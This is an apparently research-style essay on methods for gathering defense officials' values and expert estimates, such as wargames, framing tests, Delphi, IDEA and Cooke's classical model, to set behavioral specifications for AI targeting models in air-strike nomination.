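Players in a wargame have to decide under orders, with limited information, while arguing with their teammates. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The players acted as deputy cabinet officials in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where small Chinese militia vessels were maneuvering dangerously close to a US carrier group. The group's commander wanted permission to use its new AI defense system.

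Each team recommended orders to the President from a list of seven and could choose more than one. Three of the orders were about who controls the weapons: the AI picks targets and fires, the AI picks targets and a human fires, or a human does both. According to the briefing, full autonomy improves combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 percent. The researchers told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly in tests 70 to 85 percent of the time, and told the others 95 to 99 percent. They also varied how well the crew had trained. Neither difference detectably affected the teams' choices.

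This is surprising, since an error rate of 30 percent is far worse than one of 5 percent, and precision clearly mattered to Lushenko's officers. The players may have paid less attention to accuracy because they saw the figure in one line after a long briefing on fleets, air incursions and the President's priorities, whereas Lushenko's officers saw precision in a short list of features to weigh. If so, a conjoint experiment is the better guide to what officials think should matter, and a wargame is the better guide to what they would notice in a crisis. The small sample could also explain the result. If the teams split evenly, 24 saw each accuracy range, and a comparison of that size reliably detects only differences of about 40 percentage points or more.

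The players' choices also depended on the President's orders, which put American lives first, the ships second and avoiding escalation third. The choices therefore show how experts would carry out the President's ranking, which may differ from their own.

In the second half of the game, the President used the AI weapon regardless of what the teams advised, and it killed some of the Chinese militia. The teams then planned a response to China, but their list of actions did not include changing who controls the weapon. Organizers of an elicitation should ask again at this point who should control it, because officials who were happy with automatic fire may change their minds after seeing it go wrong.

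Wargames are expensive, and here 214 experts produced only 48 sets of decisions. Wargames are probably best for testing a few draft rules after cheaper formats have narrowed the options.

### Overconfidence about facts

Some items ask officials to estimate a fact, such as how often a tired officer will miss a wrong nomination. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) is the largest study of how well officials make such estimates. In it, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 judgments. The officials were students at four military education programs in Canada, the United States and Europe, and in most classes more than 90 percent of students took part.

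Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials rated 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman also scored each official by average squared error, where lower is better and answering "50 percent" every time scores 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 percent did worse than 0.250. The statements officials thought more likely were true more often, so they had some relevant knowledge, but their overconfidence canceled out the benefit.

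The officials also leaned toward believing false statements. Friedman tested this by giving half of them a question and the other half its reverse. For example, one half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions their sum averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent for 244 of the questions.

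Using words instead of numbers didn't help. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time.

A little training helped. Friedman had a random subset of officials first read a short explanation, with a graph, of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Reading it took about two minutes, and these officials' average error was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. Every panel that estimates facts has time for this training, but even the trained officials did worse on average than someone who answers "50 percent" to everything.

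Friedman acknowledges that officials put less effort into these quick survey answers than into real decisions, so the answers measure intuition. Careful analysis can produce different results. Friedman cites a study in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit and found them underconfident. The size of the bias probably also depends on the questions, because a quiz full of surprising facts makes anybody look overconfident. Still, all nineteen classes were overconfident, and so were the answers to virtually any subset of the questions.

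Equal overconfidence about targets among officers would undermine the thresholds in a specification. An officer with a *k* of 9 should nominate a site only when more than 90 percent confident that it is military. But if only 57 percent of the sites the officer feels 90 percent sure about are military, the officer is in effect applying a *k* of about 1.3. A specification should therefore tie its thresholds to measured accuracy rather than to how certain anyone feels.

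Organizers can copy Friedman's reversed questions by asking half the panel to estimate the chance that a tired officer catches a wrong nomination, and the other half the chance that the officer misses it. If the averages are 70 and 40 percent, the second average implies a catch rate of 60 percent, and 65 percent is a reasonable compromise. Organizers who use only one wording wouldn't see the discrepancy.

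### Preferences that change with the wording

Questions about preferences have no correct answers, so organizers have to look for inconsistent ones. Framing, or describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses, can cause inconsistency. In the classic example, 600 people are in danger, and most people prefer a plan that will certainly save 200 of them to a plan with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same plans are described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people will certainly die under the first, most prefer the gamble.

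Experience seems to make framing effects worse. Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014) gave intelligence agents, college students and college graduates 30 problems with gain and loss versions in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The graduates fell midway between the two groups, according to the British Psychological Society. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*, Reyna suggests that people rely more on meaning and context as they gain experience, which often improves their decisions but has predictable pitfalls.

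There were only 36 agents, and they surely differed from the students in more than experience. But the result is a good reason to test draft questions on officials, since a question that works well on students may mislead a senior analyst.

The order of questions also affects answers. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people whether harms such as the extinction of a species or the loss of a language were ever permissible, and whether they would accept particular risks of those harms. For harms they called never permissible, people accepted 36 percent of the risks when asked about the risks first, but 18 percent when asked about permissibility first. They may have been trying to stay consistent with what they had just said. Organizers can't remove this effect, but they can randomize the order and report the difference.

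People asked to put a value on something also often answer according to how important it seems and ignore how much of it is at stake, as *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) warns. An official might say that nominating a house with 3 civilians in it is 100 times as bad as missing a military site, then give the same answer for an apartment block with 300. Organizers should ask about both buildings and, if the answers match, point that out before accepting either.

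### Red lines that give way

A red line closely resembles what the psychologists Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, call a protected value, one that people refuse to trade off against other values, especially economic ones. Other researchers, including Philip Tetlock, have studied these as "sacred values". Baron and Spranca argued that protected values express rules about actions that apply whatever the consequences, so people who hold them should care little about the size of those consequences.

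Baron and Leshner tested these values and found that many were not absolute. In one experiment, people said whether acts such as causing the extinction of a fish species were unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". For half of these acts, some participants then had to think of a benefit that might justify the act. The share of absolute answers about those acts fell from 48 to 34 percent, while the share for the other acts barely changed.

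In another experiment, 49 people played regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. For a given harm, some said they would accept the wheat only if that harm would not occur, or would reject it even then. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, they approved it in 43 percent of cases. When the chance of harm was 1 in 10, they approved it in 7.5 percent. Baron and Leshner describe such absolute positions, called protected values, as strong opinions that people hold weakly.

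That seems a little too strong. Most of the absolute answers survived the challenge, and Baron and Leshner admit that people may treat a 1 in 10 million chance as zero. The participants were mostly students and internet volunteers thinking about dolphins and wheat, and officers may have thought much harder about killing. Other researchers have found firmer values. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports that people with strong protected values showed no framing effects, while those with few showed robust ones. The way researchers ask also seems to matter. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* used two methods to test whether people neglect quantity and replicated the effect with only one.

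Question wording and format matter more for red lines than for other preferences because a red line is absolute. Careless wording that moves an official's *k* from 19 to 30 raises the confidence threshold only from 95 to 97 percent, but wording that moves an official from "rarely" to "never" will make the model refuse even when refusing would lead to hundreds of deaths. An absolute answer also makes an average meaningless, as Baron and Leshner point out, because one infinite value outweighs everyone else's. Anyone who wants a particular result can get closer to it by choosing the format, since abstract questions about single acts tend to produce red lines and forced choices with tiny probabilities tend to remove them.

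Challenging people's answers is a good idea, but it should apply to answers that permit an act as well as those that forbid it. Baron and Leshner asked people only for reasons to permit an act, so organizers should also ask officials who would permit one to imagine the case where they would most regret it.

It helps to ask officials why they consider an act unacceptable. Baron and Leshner offered 50 people a list of reasons. In 38 percent of cases, people couldn't imagine any situation that would justify the act. In 28 percent, they wanted a general rule with exceptions when "we are sure enough". In 9 percent, they thought that justified exceptions exist but that people can't recognize them, so it's best never to act. Each reason calls for a different rule. A model should refuse to do what officials can't imagine justifying. If they want exceptions, the specification can name who may grant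 them. If they doubt that anyone can recognize the exceptions, the model should refuse for now, though better tests of its judgment might change their minds.

Officials may also overlook the people harmed when a model refuses. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with protected values were especially biased against harmful acts compared with harmful omissions. A model's refusal is an omission, so an official who thinks about the civilians who might die if the model nominates a target may not think about the soldiers who die because nobody found a missile battery, unless the question mentions those soldiers.

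### Rewriting a bad question

"Should AI make lethal decisions?" is a bad question to ask officials. "AI" could mean a missile defense system or a chatbot, and "make" could mean suggesting a target or firing at it. Officials also have to guess how often the system errs, and they can answer "no" without considering what would happen instead.

The first step is to name the system and the act, as in "Should a language model that reads drone video and intercepted messages nominate buildings for air strikes?" Officials can then picture the same thing, but they will still imagine different error rates, so an optimist and a pessimist with identical values could disagree.

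The next step is to add the error rate to the question as a count, such as "The model nominates 200 buildings a week, of which 8 are civilian." Organizers should tell the panel to accept these numbers even if they seem doubtful, because the aim is to learn the officials' values. Officials can dispute the numbers in a separate exercise.

An item that says only that there is a human in the loop doesn't describe the review well enough. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, both times with humans in the loop, and automation contributed to the operators' failure to understand what the system was doing, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). The item should state how long an officer has to review each nomination, how many mistakes officers catch, and whether they have the authority to reject a nomination. It should also state who approves the strike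 and that the procedure is lawful, so that nobody answers "no" on legal grounds.

The last ingredient is the alternative. Without the model, suppose human analysts nominate 100 buildings a week, of which 4 are civilian. Half the panel then gets this version:

> Your forces are fighting a conventional war. A language model reads drone video and intercepted messages and nominates buildings for air strikes. It nominates 200 a week, of which 192 are military. An officer has ten minutes to check each building, may reject any, and stops six of the eight mistakes. A commander approves every strike, and the procedure is lawful. Without the model, analysts would nominate 100 buildings a week, of which 96 are military, and the officer would stop three of the four mistakes. The model lets your forces strike 96 more military buildings a week. Should the model nominate these targets?

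The other half gets this one:

> Your forces are fighting a conventional war. A language model reads drone video and intercepted messages and nominates 200 buildings a week for air strikes. Of these buildings, 8 are civilian. An officer has ten minutes to check each building, may reject any of them, and misses 2 of the 8 civilian ones. A commander approves every strike, and the procedure is lawful. Without the model, analysts would nominate 100 buildings a week, including 4 civilian ones, and the officer would miss 1 of the 4. Using the model therefore leads your forces to strike one more civilian building a week. Should the model refuse to nominate these targets?

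The facts are the same in both. If officers and commanders approve every military site, the model adds 96 military buildings and one civilian building a week. An official who judges only by these consequences should therefore accept the model if their *k* is below 96 and reject it if their *k* is above 96. Of the two officials from the earlier example, the one with a *k* of 19 would accept it and the one with a *k* of 99 would reject it.

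Suppose 75 percent of the first group say the model should nominate, and 45 percent of the second group say it should refuse, which leaves 55 percent in favor. Organizers should report support as between 55 and 75 percent and avoid writing a rule that depends on the exact figure. They also shouldn't be too quick to attribute the gap to the wording, because with 40 officials in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of around 20 points. The two versions differ both in what they emphasize and in whether "yes" means nominating or refusing, and a larger panel could use four versions to separate these effects. A panel of only 12 is too small to split, so it would be better to give everyone one version now and the other a month later.

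To find red lines, organizers can then change one detail at a time. They could ask officials who accepted the model whether they would still accept it if the review time were twenty seconds, or if the nominations included a hospital. They could ask those who rejected it whether they would accept one extra civilian building a year instead of one a week. Those who now accept it have a *k* between 96 and about 5,000, and the specification needs a very strict threshold for them. Those who still refuse probably have a red line if they refuse in both wordings, a month apart, knowing how many missile batteries the refusal would leave standing.

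## Getting factual estimates from a panel

Nobody can measure in advance how often a targeting model will nominate civilian buildings once the enemy starts using decoys, so somebody has to estimate it. The US Air Force had a similar problem in 1951. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised it, asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by three quarters, according to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* Four were economists, and the others were a systems analyst, an electronics engineer and a specialist in physical vulnerability.

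The panelists answered a series of questionnaires anonymously. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their last from 167 to about 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The highest answer went from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest. The study stayed secret for about ten years before Dalkey and Helmer described the method publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963).

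Nobody ever learned the right answer, so nobody knows whether the experts' estimates became more accurate as they converged.

### Delphi

Members of a Delphi panel answer the same numerical questions in private. The organizers then send everyone a summary, usually the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and members may revise their estimates. In later rounds, the organizers ask anyone whose answer is still far from the median to justify it. They circulate these reasons without names, collect counterarguments and ask for new estimates. The final median is the panel's answer. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) notes that opinions normally still differ somewhat at the end and that organizers don't try to make the panel unanimous.

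RAND designed Delphi to avoid the problems of committees. Dalkey cited studies in which the person who talked most swayed the group, regardless of how much they knew. Rank probably makes this worse in the military. A captain who knows that the night shift barely checks nominations may not want to contradict a general in a meeting, but can report the problem on an anonymous form.

### Whether agreement means accuracy

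Delphi panels usually converge. Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that the spread of answers shrank from round to round in most of RAND's experiments. There is only weak evidence that this convergence is a sign the panel has found the answer.

In an experiment that Dalkey described in 1967, 23 people answered twenty questions whose answers could be found in an almanac, saw feedback on the group's answers, and answered again. A control group of 11 answered the same questions twice without feedback or a reminder of their first answers. On all but two questions, the control group converged about as much as the feedback group, and its second answers were just as accurate. Most of the benefit seems to have come from reconsidering the questions rather than from the feedback.

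The feedback pulled people's answers toward the middle. On every question, the middle half of the feedback group's second answers fell inside the middle half of its first answers. In the control group, this happened on only 13 of the 20 questions. An organizer who reported a false median could presumably pull answers toward that instead.

More rounds don't necessarily make answers more accurate. Dalkey also had ten graduate students answer questions over four rounds, and their second-round answers were more accurate than their final ones. They may have been tired, or they may have run out of relevant information by the second round and their answers began to drift.

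The best evidence for Delphi comes from *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), which reported ten experiments with university students, who gave about 13,000 answers. Anonymous feedback improved the group's estimate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made it worse. Dalkey also found that the more the first-round answers differed, the larger their average error was. Early disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but later rounds hide it. If a panel's estimates of the error rate with decoys run from 2 to 30 percent at first and from 5 to 8 percent at the end, organizers should report both ranges, because the official who said 30 may be the only one who has seen the decoys.

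*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a critique RAND prepared for the Air Force, was much harsher. After examining about 150 studies, Sackman called the agreement Delphi produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" and recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until somebody validated it.

Sackman's criticism of Delphi seems too strong, since he mostly compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and admitted he had no proof that most of its results were wrong. But Dalkey's good results came from students answering almanac questions, so they don't show that officers' estimates of a new weapon's performance would also improve. Delphi is a reasonable way to collect estimates and the reasons behind them, as long as organizers stop after two or three rounds and don't present convergence as evidence that the panel is right.

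### IDEA and the Sheffield framework

Two newer protocols let experts talk to each other. One is IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate." Experts first study the problem, and each makes a private estimate. They then see everyone's estimates and discuss them in person or by email. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organizers combine these, usually with equal weights. The experts don't have to agree, so a captain can listen to a general's reasoning and still give a different estimate.

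Organizers who use IDEA often ask each expert for four numbers per quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues report in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that experts who answer this way are less overconfident than those who have to give a range for a fixed level of confidence. This is a reason to use the format with defense officials, since those Friedman studied were overconfident.

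An officer might give a best estimate that tired reviewers catch 65 percent of wrong nominations, and be 50 percent confident that the true figure is between 40 and 80 percent. A colleague might be 90 percent confident in a different range. To compare the two ranges, organizers convert both to the same confidence level, such as 80 percent. For the first officer, they multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by 80/50, which gives a range of 25 to 89 percent.

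Hemming and colleagues used IDEA by email with 58 experts in eight groups. The experts predicted thirteen results of future monitoring on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral would bleach at a particular reef. Once the monitoring data came in, the researchers found that feedback and discussion had improved the final estimates, though RAND's control group makes it unclear how much of the gain came from simply answering a second time. The groups' averages were often more accurate than their median member. Some individuals were more accurate than their group, but organizers could not have identified them in advance by their credentials. Giving more weight to senior members of a defense panel might therefore not improve its estimates.

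The Sheffield framework ends with a single probability distribution that the whole group accepts. A facilitator first asks each expert privately how likely they consider different values. The experts then meet, explain their differences and try to agree. If they can't, the facilitator asks them how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) mentions clinicians who used the framework to estimate multiple myeloma patients' survival after a new cell therapy, beyond the period the existing study covered. Officers face a similar problem when they have a few months' experience of a new targeting model and have to predict how it will perform over a year.

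The framework relies heavily on the facilitator. Soares and colleagues warn that pushing for consensus can make the distribution too narrow, and that group interaction can introduce its own biases. A facilitator who is a major may struggle to stop a general from dominating the meeting.

### Cooke's classical model

These protocols usually give every expert's estimate equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model to give more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. Organizers score the experts on seed questions. Self-ratings wouldn't be a reliable substitute, because Dalkey found no significant correlation between people's ratings of their own competence and their individual accuracy.

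For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers: a 5th percentile, which the expert thinks has a 5 percent chance of being above the truth, a median, and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into the bins in the proportions *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organizers count the true values of the seed questions to find the actual proportions, *s*, and measure how far these are from *p*:

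*I* = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄).

This equals zero for a perfect match and grows as the proportions diverge. With *N* seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2*NI*. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

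Suppose Officer A answers ten seed questions. Two true values fall below A's 5th percentile, three fall in each of the middle bins and two fall above the 95th percentile, so *s* = (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2). Then *I* is 0.311, 2*NI* is 6.22 and the score is about 0.10. Officer A looks overconfident, because four of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have contained nine, but ten questions are too few to rule out bad luck. Officer B has *s* = (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3), so *I* is 1.388, 2*NI* is 27.8 and the score is about 0.000004. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation for B's score.

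An expert can be well calibrated and still give ranges too wide to be of any use, so organizers also calculate an information score. It measures how far an expert's distribution is from a flat one, which treats all values in the plausible range as equally likely. For most quantities, this range runs from the lowest to the highest number that any expert gives, plus 10 percent at each end. (For a seed question, organizers extend it to include the truth if necessary.) For a percentage they can simply use 0 to 100. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the shares of the range that the expert's four bins take up, the information score for a question is

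*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄).

An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 percent gets a score of 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 percent gets about 1.15. Organizers average the scores over all the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, and it is zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. If Officer A's ranges are typically as wide as 30 to 70 and Officer B's as narrow as 40 to 60, their information scores are 0.55 and 1.15. Multiplying these by their calibration scores of 0.10 and 0.000004 gives 0.055 for A and 0.0000046 for B, so A gets more than 99.9 percent of the weight. Organizers can try several cutoffs and keep the one whose combined distribution scores best on the seed questions. Sometimes that leaves only one expert with any weight.

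Ten seed questions are enough only for a rough test, according to *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021). With ten questions, a perfect score would require half a true value to fall into some bins, which is impossible, so nobody can score above 0.83. Small differences in score also mean little. In one example, two experts give identical ranges, but one has medians that are exactly right on four questions. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because a true value that equals the median counts as falling in the bin below it. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop of a day or more.

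### How much weighting helps

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) provides the largest body of evidence. It covers 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, low enough that bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

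They compared ways of getting a single best estimate against a baseline, the plain average of the experts' medians. They reported a 46 percent improvement from combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result, and a 65 percent improvement when they used performance weights instead. An earlier draft, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), gives 29 and 58 percent for the same two methods over the same baseline, and 43 percent for a weighted average of medians.

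The 65 percent means that the baseline's typical error was 1.65 times the error with performance weights, so performance weights reduced error by about 39 percent. Equal weights reduced it by about 32 percent. Dividing one ratio by the other shows that the error with performance weights was only about 12 percent smaller than with equal weights, so most of the gain came from combining whole distributions.

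For example, suppose one expert is nearly sure that a model's error rate with decoys is between 0 and 1 percent, and another is nearly sure that it is between 10 and 11 percent. If organizers average the ends of these ranges, they get 5 to 6 percent, which neither expert believes. If they combine the distributions instead, the result shows that the rate could be very low or quite high, so someone needs to find out which.

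Weighting experts by their performance improves the range of uncertainty more than the best estimate. To test the weights fairly, Cooke and colleagues set them using about 80 percent of each study's seed questions and scored them on the rest, repeating this over many different splits. Performance weights had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they produced narrower ranges. Their calibration was slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, but both did well, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5.

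Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are really better than others or just luckier. They shuffled each panel's answers at random among its members a thousand times. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95 percent of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. But they estimate that in about a fifth of the studies there may have been no real differences between the experts, in which case weighting their answers differently would not help.

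There are reasons not to expect too much from performance weights. Cooke invented the method, and it would be good to see similar results from people with less of a stake in it. Hemming and colleagues applied performance weights to the reef estimates and concluded that they can improve a panel's judgments, but that nobody can guarantee this in advance. Hanea and Nane, who favor the method, acknowledge that equal weights often do about as well when organizers want only a best estimate. The weights can also change greatly with the choice of seed questions. A study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and analysts calculated the weights from different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight under at least one set, and seven of those eight could receive either none of the weight or all of it, depending on the set.

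### Choosing a protocol

Soares and colleagues found little or no empirical evidence to guide the choice between protocols, so organizers have to go by practical constraints.

| Protocol | When to choose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Many experts who can't meet | Convergence can hide real disagreement |
| IDEA | Experts who know different things and should compare notes | Members may still defer to whoever dominates the discussion |
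| Sheffield framework | A new system about which each expert knows only a little | Pressure to agree can make the range too narrow |
| Classical model | Important quantities with at least ten good seed questions | Experts must think in percentiles, and good seed questions take work to write |

Organizers can also mix the protocols. For a panel on targeting software, IDEA with seed questions looks like the best default. Officers and engineers can tell each other what they know, and the private second estimate gives junior members some protection. The organizers can then calculate both equal and performance weights and use whichever does better on the seed questions, if they commit to this rule before they see the answers. If there isn't time to write good seed questions, equal weights are a reasonable substitute.

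### What a panel can estimate about military AI

Organizers shouldn't ask a panel to estimate anything that can easily be measured. If the developer can measure the model's error rate in clear weather by running it on 5,000 images of buildings, the organizers don't need a colonel's estimate. Panels are more useful for conditions that testers can't reproduce or haven't yet tested.

Error rates suit these methods well because defense organizations can create their own seed questions. Hanea and Nane consider the best seed questions to be predictions about the same subject that can be checked soon after the elicitation. For example, a panel could predict how many of 500 images the model will get wrong in next month's fog trial. The next best are questions about unpublished results from past tests, provided that nobody on the panel has seen them. Seed questions should have the same format as the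 ones the organizers want answered, and they shouldn't test memory.

Officers can also estimate how long a reviewer will spend on each nomination when 200 arrive in one night, or how many of 60 planted mistakes a tired shift will catch. Organizers can check some of these estimates with a drill, then ask the most accurate officers about conditions that no drill reproduces, such as the third week of a real war. They should repeat the exercise after a major update to the model, since an officer who knew the old version's mistakes may not know the new one's.

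Escalation risks are much harder to estimate. A panel might estimate the chance that China would fire on a US ship within a week if an American AI weapon killed Chinese sailors. But the usual form of the classical model handles only continuous quantities, and the version for yes-or-no events needs many more seeds. Organizers could instead score officials on ordinary geopolitical predictions, using average squared error as Friedman did, though skill at predicting next month's naval patrols may not carry over to an unprecedented crisis. The database that Cooke and colleagues used includes panels on terrorism, geopolitics and political violence, so experts have at least tried questions in this area. The resulting estimates may be better than an unexamined hunch, but a specification shouldn't depend on whether the risk is 5 or 10 percent.

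Checking a panel's answers to seed questions would also make the panel harder for an institution to dismiss. According to Cooke and colleagues, the US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted experts' probabilities in 1976 and dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them.

### Weighting officials' values by their knowledge

There are no seed questions about what is acceptable, so organizers may be tempted to use questions about the law or the system's performance instead, and give officials who do well on these more say over how many wrong nominations to tolerate.

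This would be a mistake. Hanea and Nane see no reason to think skill at one type of question carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. If skill doesn't carry over between two kinds of estimate, it is unlikely to carry over from estimates to values.

Such weights would also shift influence between professions, since legal questions favor lawyers and performance questions favor testers. Because the classical model can give one person nearly all the weight, that person's *k* could override everyone else's. For example, if Officer A has a *k* of 19, Officer B has a *k* of 99, and A gets nearly all the weight for doing better on ten questions about fog, the specification would use 19.

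Organizers can still use questions about law and performance to check that officials understand what they are judging. Before asking whether the model should nominate targets, organizers can ask who must approve a strike and how many wrong nominations get past the reviewing officer. An official who believes that the reviewer catches everything is in effect answering a question about a safer system. The organizers should correct the mistake and ask again. They need not give that official's answer less weight, because the error was factual and the official's values may be as sound as anyone else's.

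Unlike the question of whether a system is acceptable, the related question "What percentage of targeting officers would accept this system?" has an answer that organizers could check against a survey. But the scores would measure how well officials know their colleagues' opinions. An official who correctly predicts that 95 percent would accept the system may still have good reasons to be among the other 5 percent.

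## Discussing values in a group

Deliberation is discussion in which participants exchange reasons before giving or revising their judgments. If a survey shows only that 95 percent of targeting officers would accept a system, deliberation lets those officers find out why the other 5 percent wouldn't. For example, an officer who has watched the software mistake a school for a barracks can tell colleagues who haven't. Organizers can also correct misunderstandings as they come up and work out whether people who disagree have different values or only believe different facts.

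An online exercise in the Netherlands shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Researchers at Delft University of Technology gave experts on autonomous weapons a scenario in which an armed drone protects soldiers who are clearing explosives from a road. The drone detects people behind a rock aiming weapons at the soldiers. In some versions it also recognizes their faces and identifies them with 99 percent confidence as members of an enemy group. Military participants thought this figure made the system more reliable, while a computer vision expert thought it was too uncertain to be an improvement.

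Organizers might have concluded from a survey that the officers were more comfortable with machines that kill. The discussion showed that the two sides disagreed at least partly about how much to trust a confidence score. Testers can settle that by checking how often the system is right when it reports 99 percent confidence.

### Running a session

Suppose organizers want to know whether a model should keep nominating buildings for air strikes when officers have only twenty seconds to check each one. They could bring 24 officials together for a day.

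A week before the discussion, everyone gets a briefing of a few pages on how the model works, how often it errs, what the law requires, and the best arguments on each side. A supporter and an opponent of the system should both approve the text. Each official then privately writes down a first judgment, the main reason for it, and an estimate of how many wrong nominations the officers would miss. Without these first answers, organizers couldn't tell later who had changed their mind.

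The officials split into four groups of six, each with at least one analyst, operator, military lawyer and civilian policy official. Each group's facilitator should come from outside the members' chain of command. The group first works out what its members disagree about. If one member thinks hurried officers will miss a tenth of the mistakes and another thinks they will miss half, the facilitator asks both to assume a quarter and answer the main question again. If they now agree, their dispute was factual, and a drill or an estimation panel can settle it. If they still disagree, they probably differ over values or law, and the group should spend its time on that.

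Each group also lists the questions it can't answer. All the officials then meet and put these questions to two experts who disagree, such as an engineer who worked on the model and an investigator of civilian deaths. Each expert can point out what the other left out.

Finally, the officials answer the original question again in private, worded exactly as before. Organizers report both sets of answers and the reasons for them. Anyone who still disagrees with the majority can write a paragraph for the record, since the majority may not describe the objection fairly.

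### What defense organizations have tried

The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI came out of a long consultation by the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers then chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The board's *AI Principles* describes closed meetings with experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford in early 2019, along with two public hearings. The board deliberately invited people with differing levels of support for the Pentagon, including an organizer from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an adviser from the Red Cross, and Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI.

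A working group from about 25 organizations, including the military services and their lawyers, met monthly. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians also "cross-examined" the draft principles. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, adds that the process included a tabletop exercise and a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for weaknesses in a plan.

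The cross-examination is the part most worth copying, because it gave serving leaders a specific text to criticize. The board says it refined its recommendations after they pointed out operational problems. But the process was more a consultation than an elicitation, since the board's members and staff wrote the principles. Their account includes no votes or list of rejected objections. They also note that the outside experts don't necessarily endorse the result. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the generals agreed with the final text, or what the others would have changed.

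Australian defense organizations collected much more data at a three-day workshop in Canberra in 2019, which Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. The 104 participants came from 45 organizations and worked in small groups, each discussing a different use of AI, such as applying force or managing logistics. Participants used an online platform to post short claims about what AI should or shouldn't do, attach evidence for or against them, and vote. Organizers encouraged people to post claims they doubted or didn't believe, which probably made it easier to raise an unpopular idea.

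Only 56 of the 104 people used the platform, but they posted 84 claims and 227 pieces of evidence and cast 964 votes. A claim counted toward the report's list of topics only if more than 80 percent of voters agreed with it, more than 11 people had contributed, and it had enough good evidence. Since the average claim received 11 or 12 votes, agreement from about ten people could have been enough for a claim to qualify.

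Organizers sorted the successful claims into five areas: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. They also produced a checklist, a risk matrix and a template for contractors' assurance plans. These tools are more practical than the Pentagon's principles. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group later tried the method on a hypothetical system that lets one operator manage several uncrewed vehicles, and found critical gaps in policy, including policy on accountability for decisions people make with AI.

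The 80 percent threshold is a serious drawback for anyone writing a behavioral specification. If half the participants think a model may nominate targets with twenty seconds of review and half think it may not, the report omits the claim, even though a developer urgently needs guidance on it. Organizers who copy the method should publish the contested claims too.

### Whether discussion changes minds

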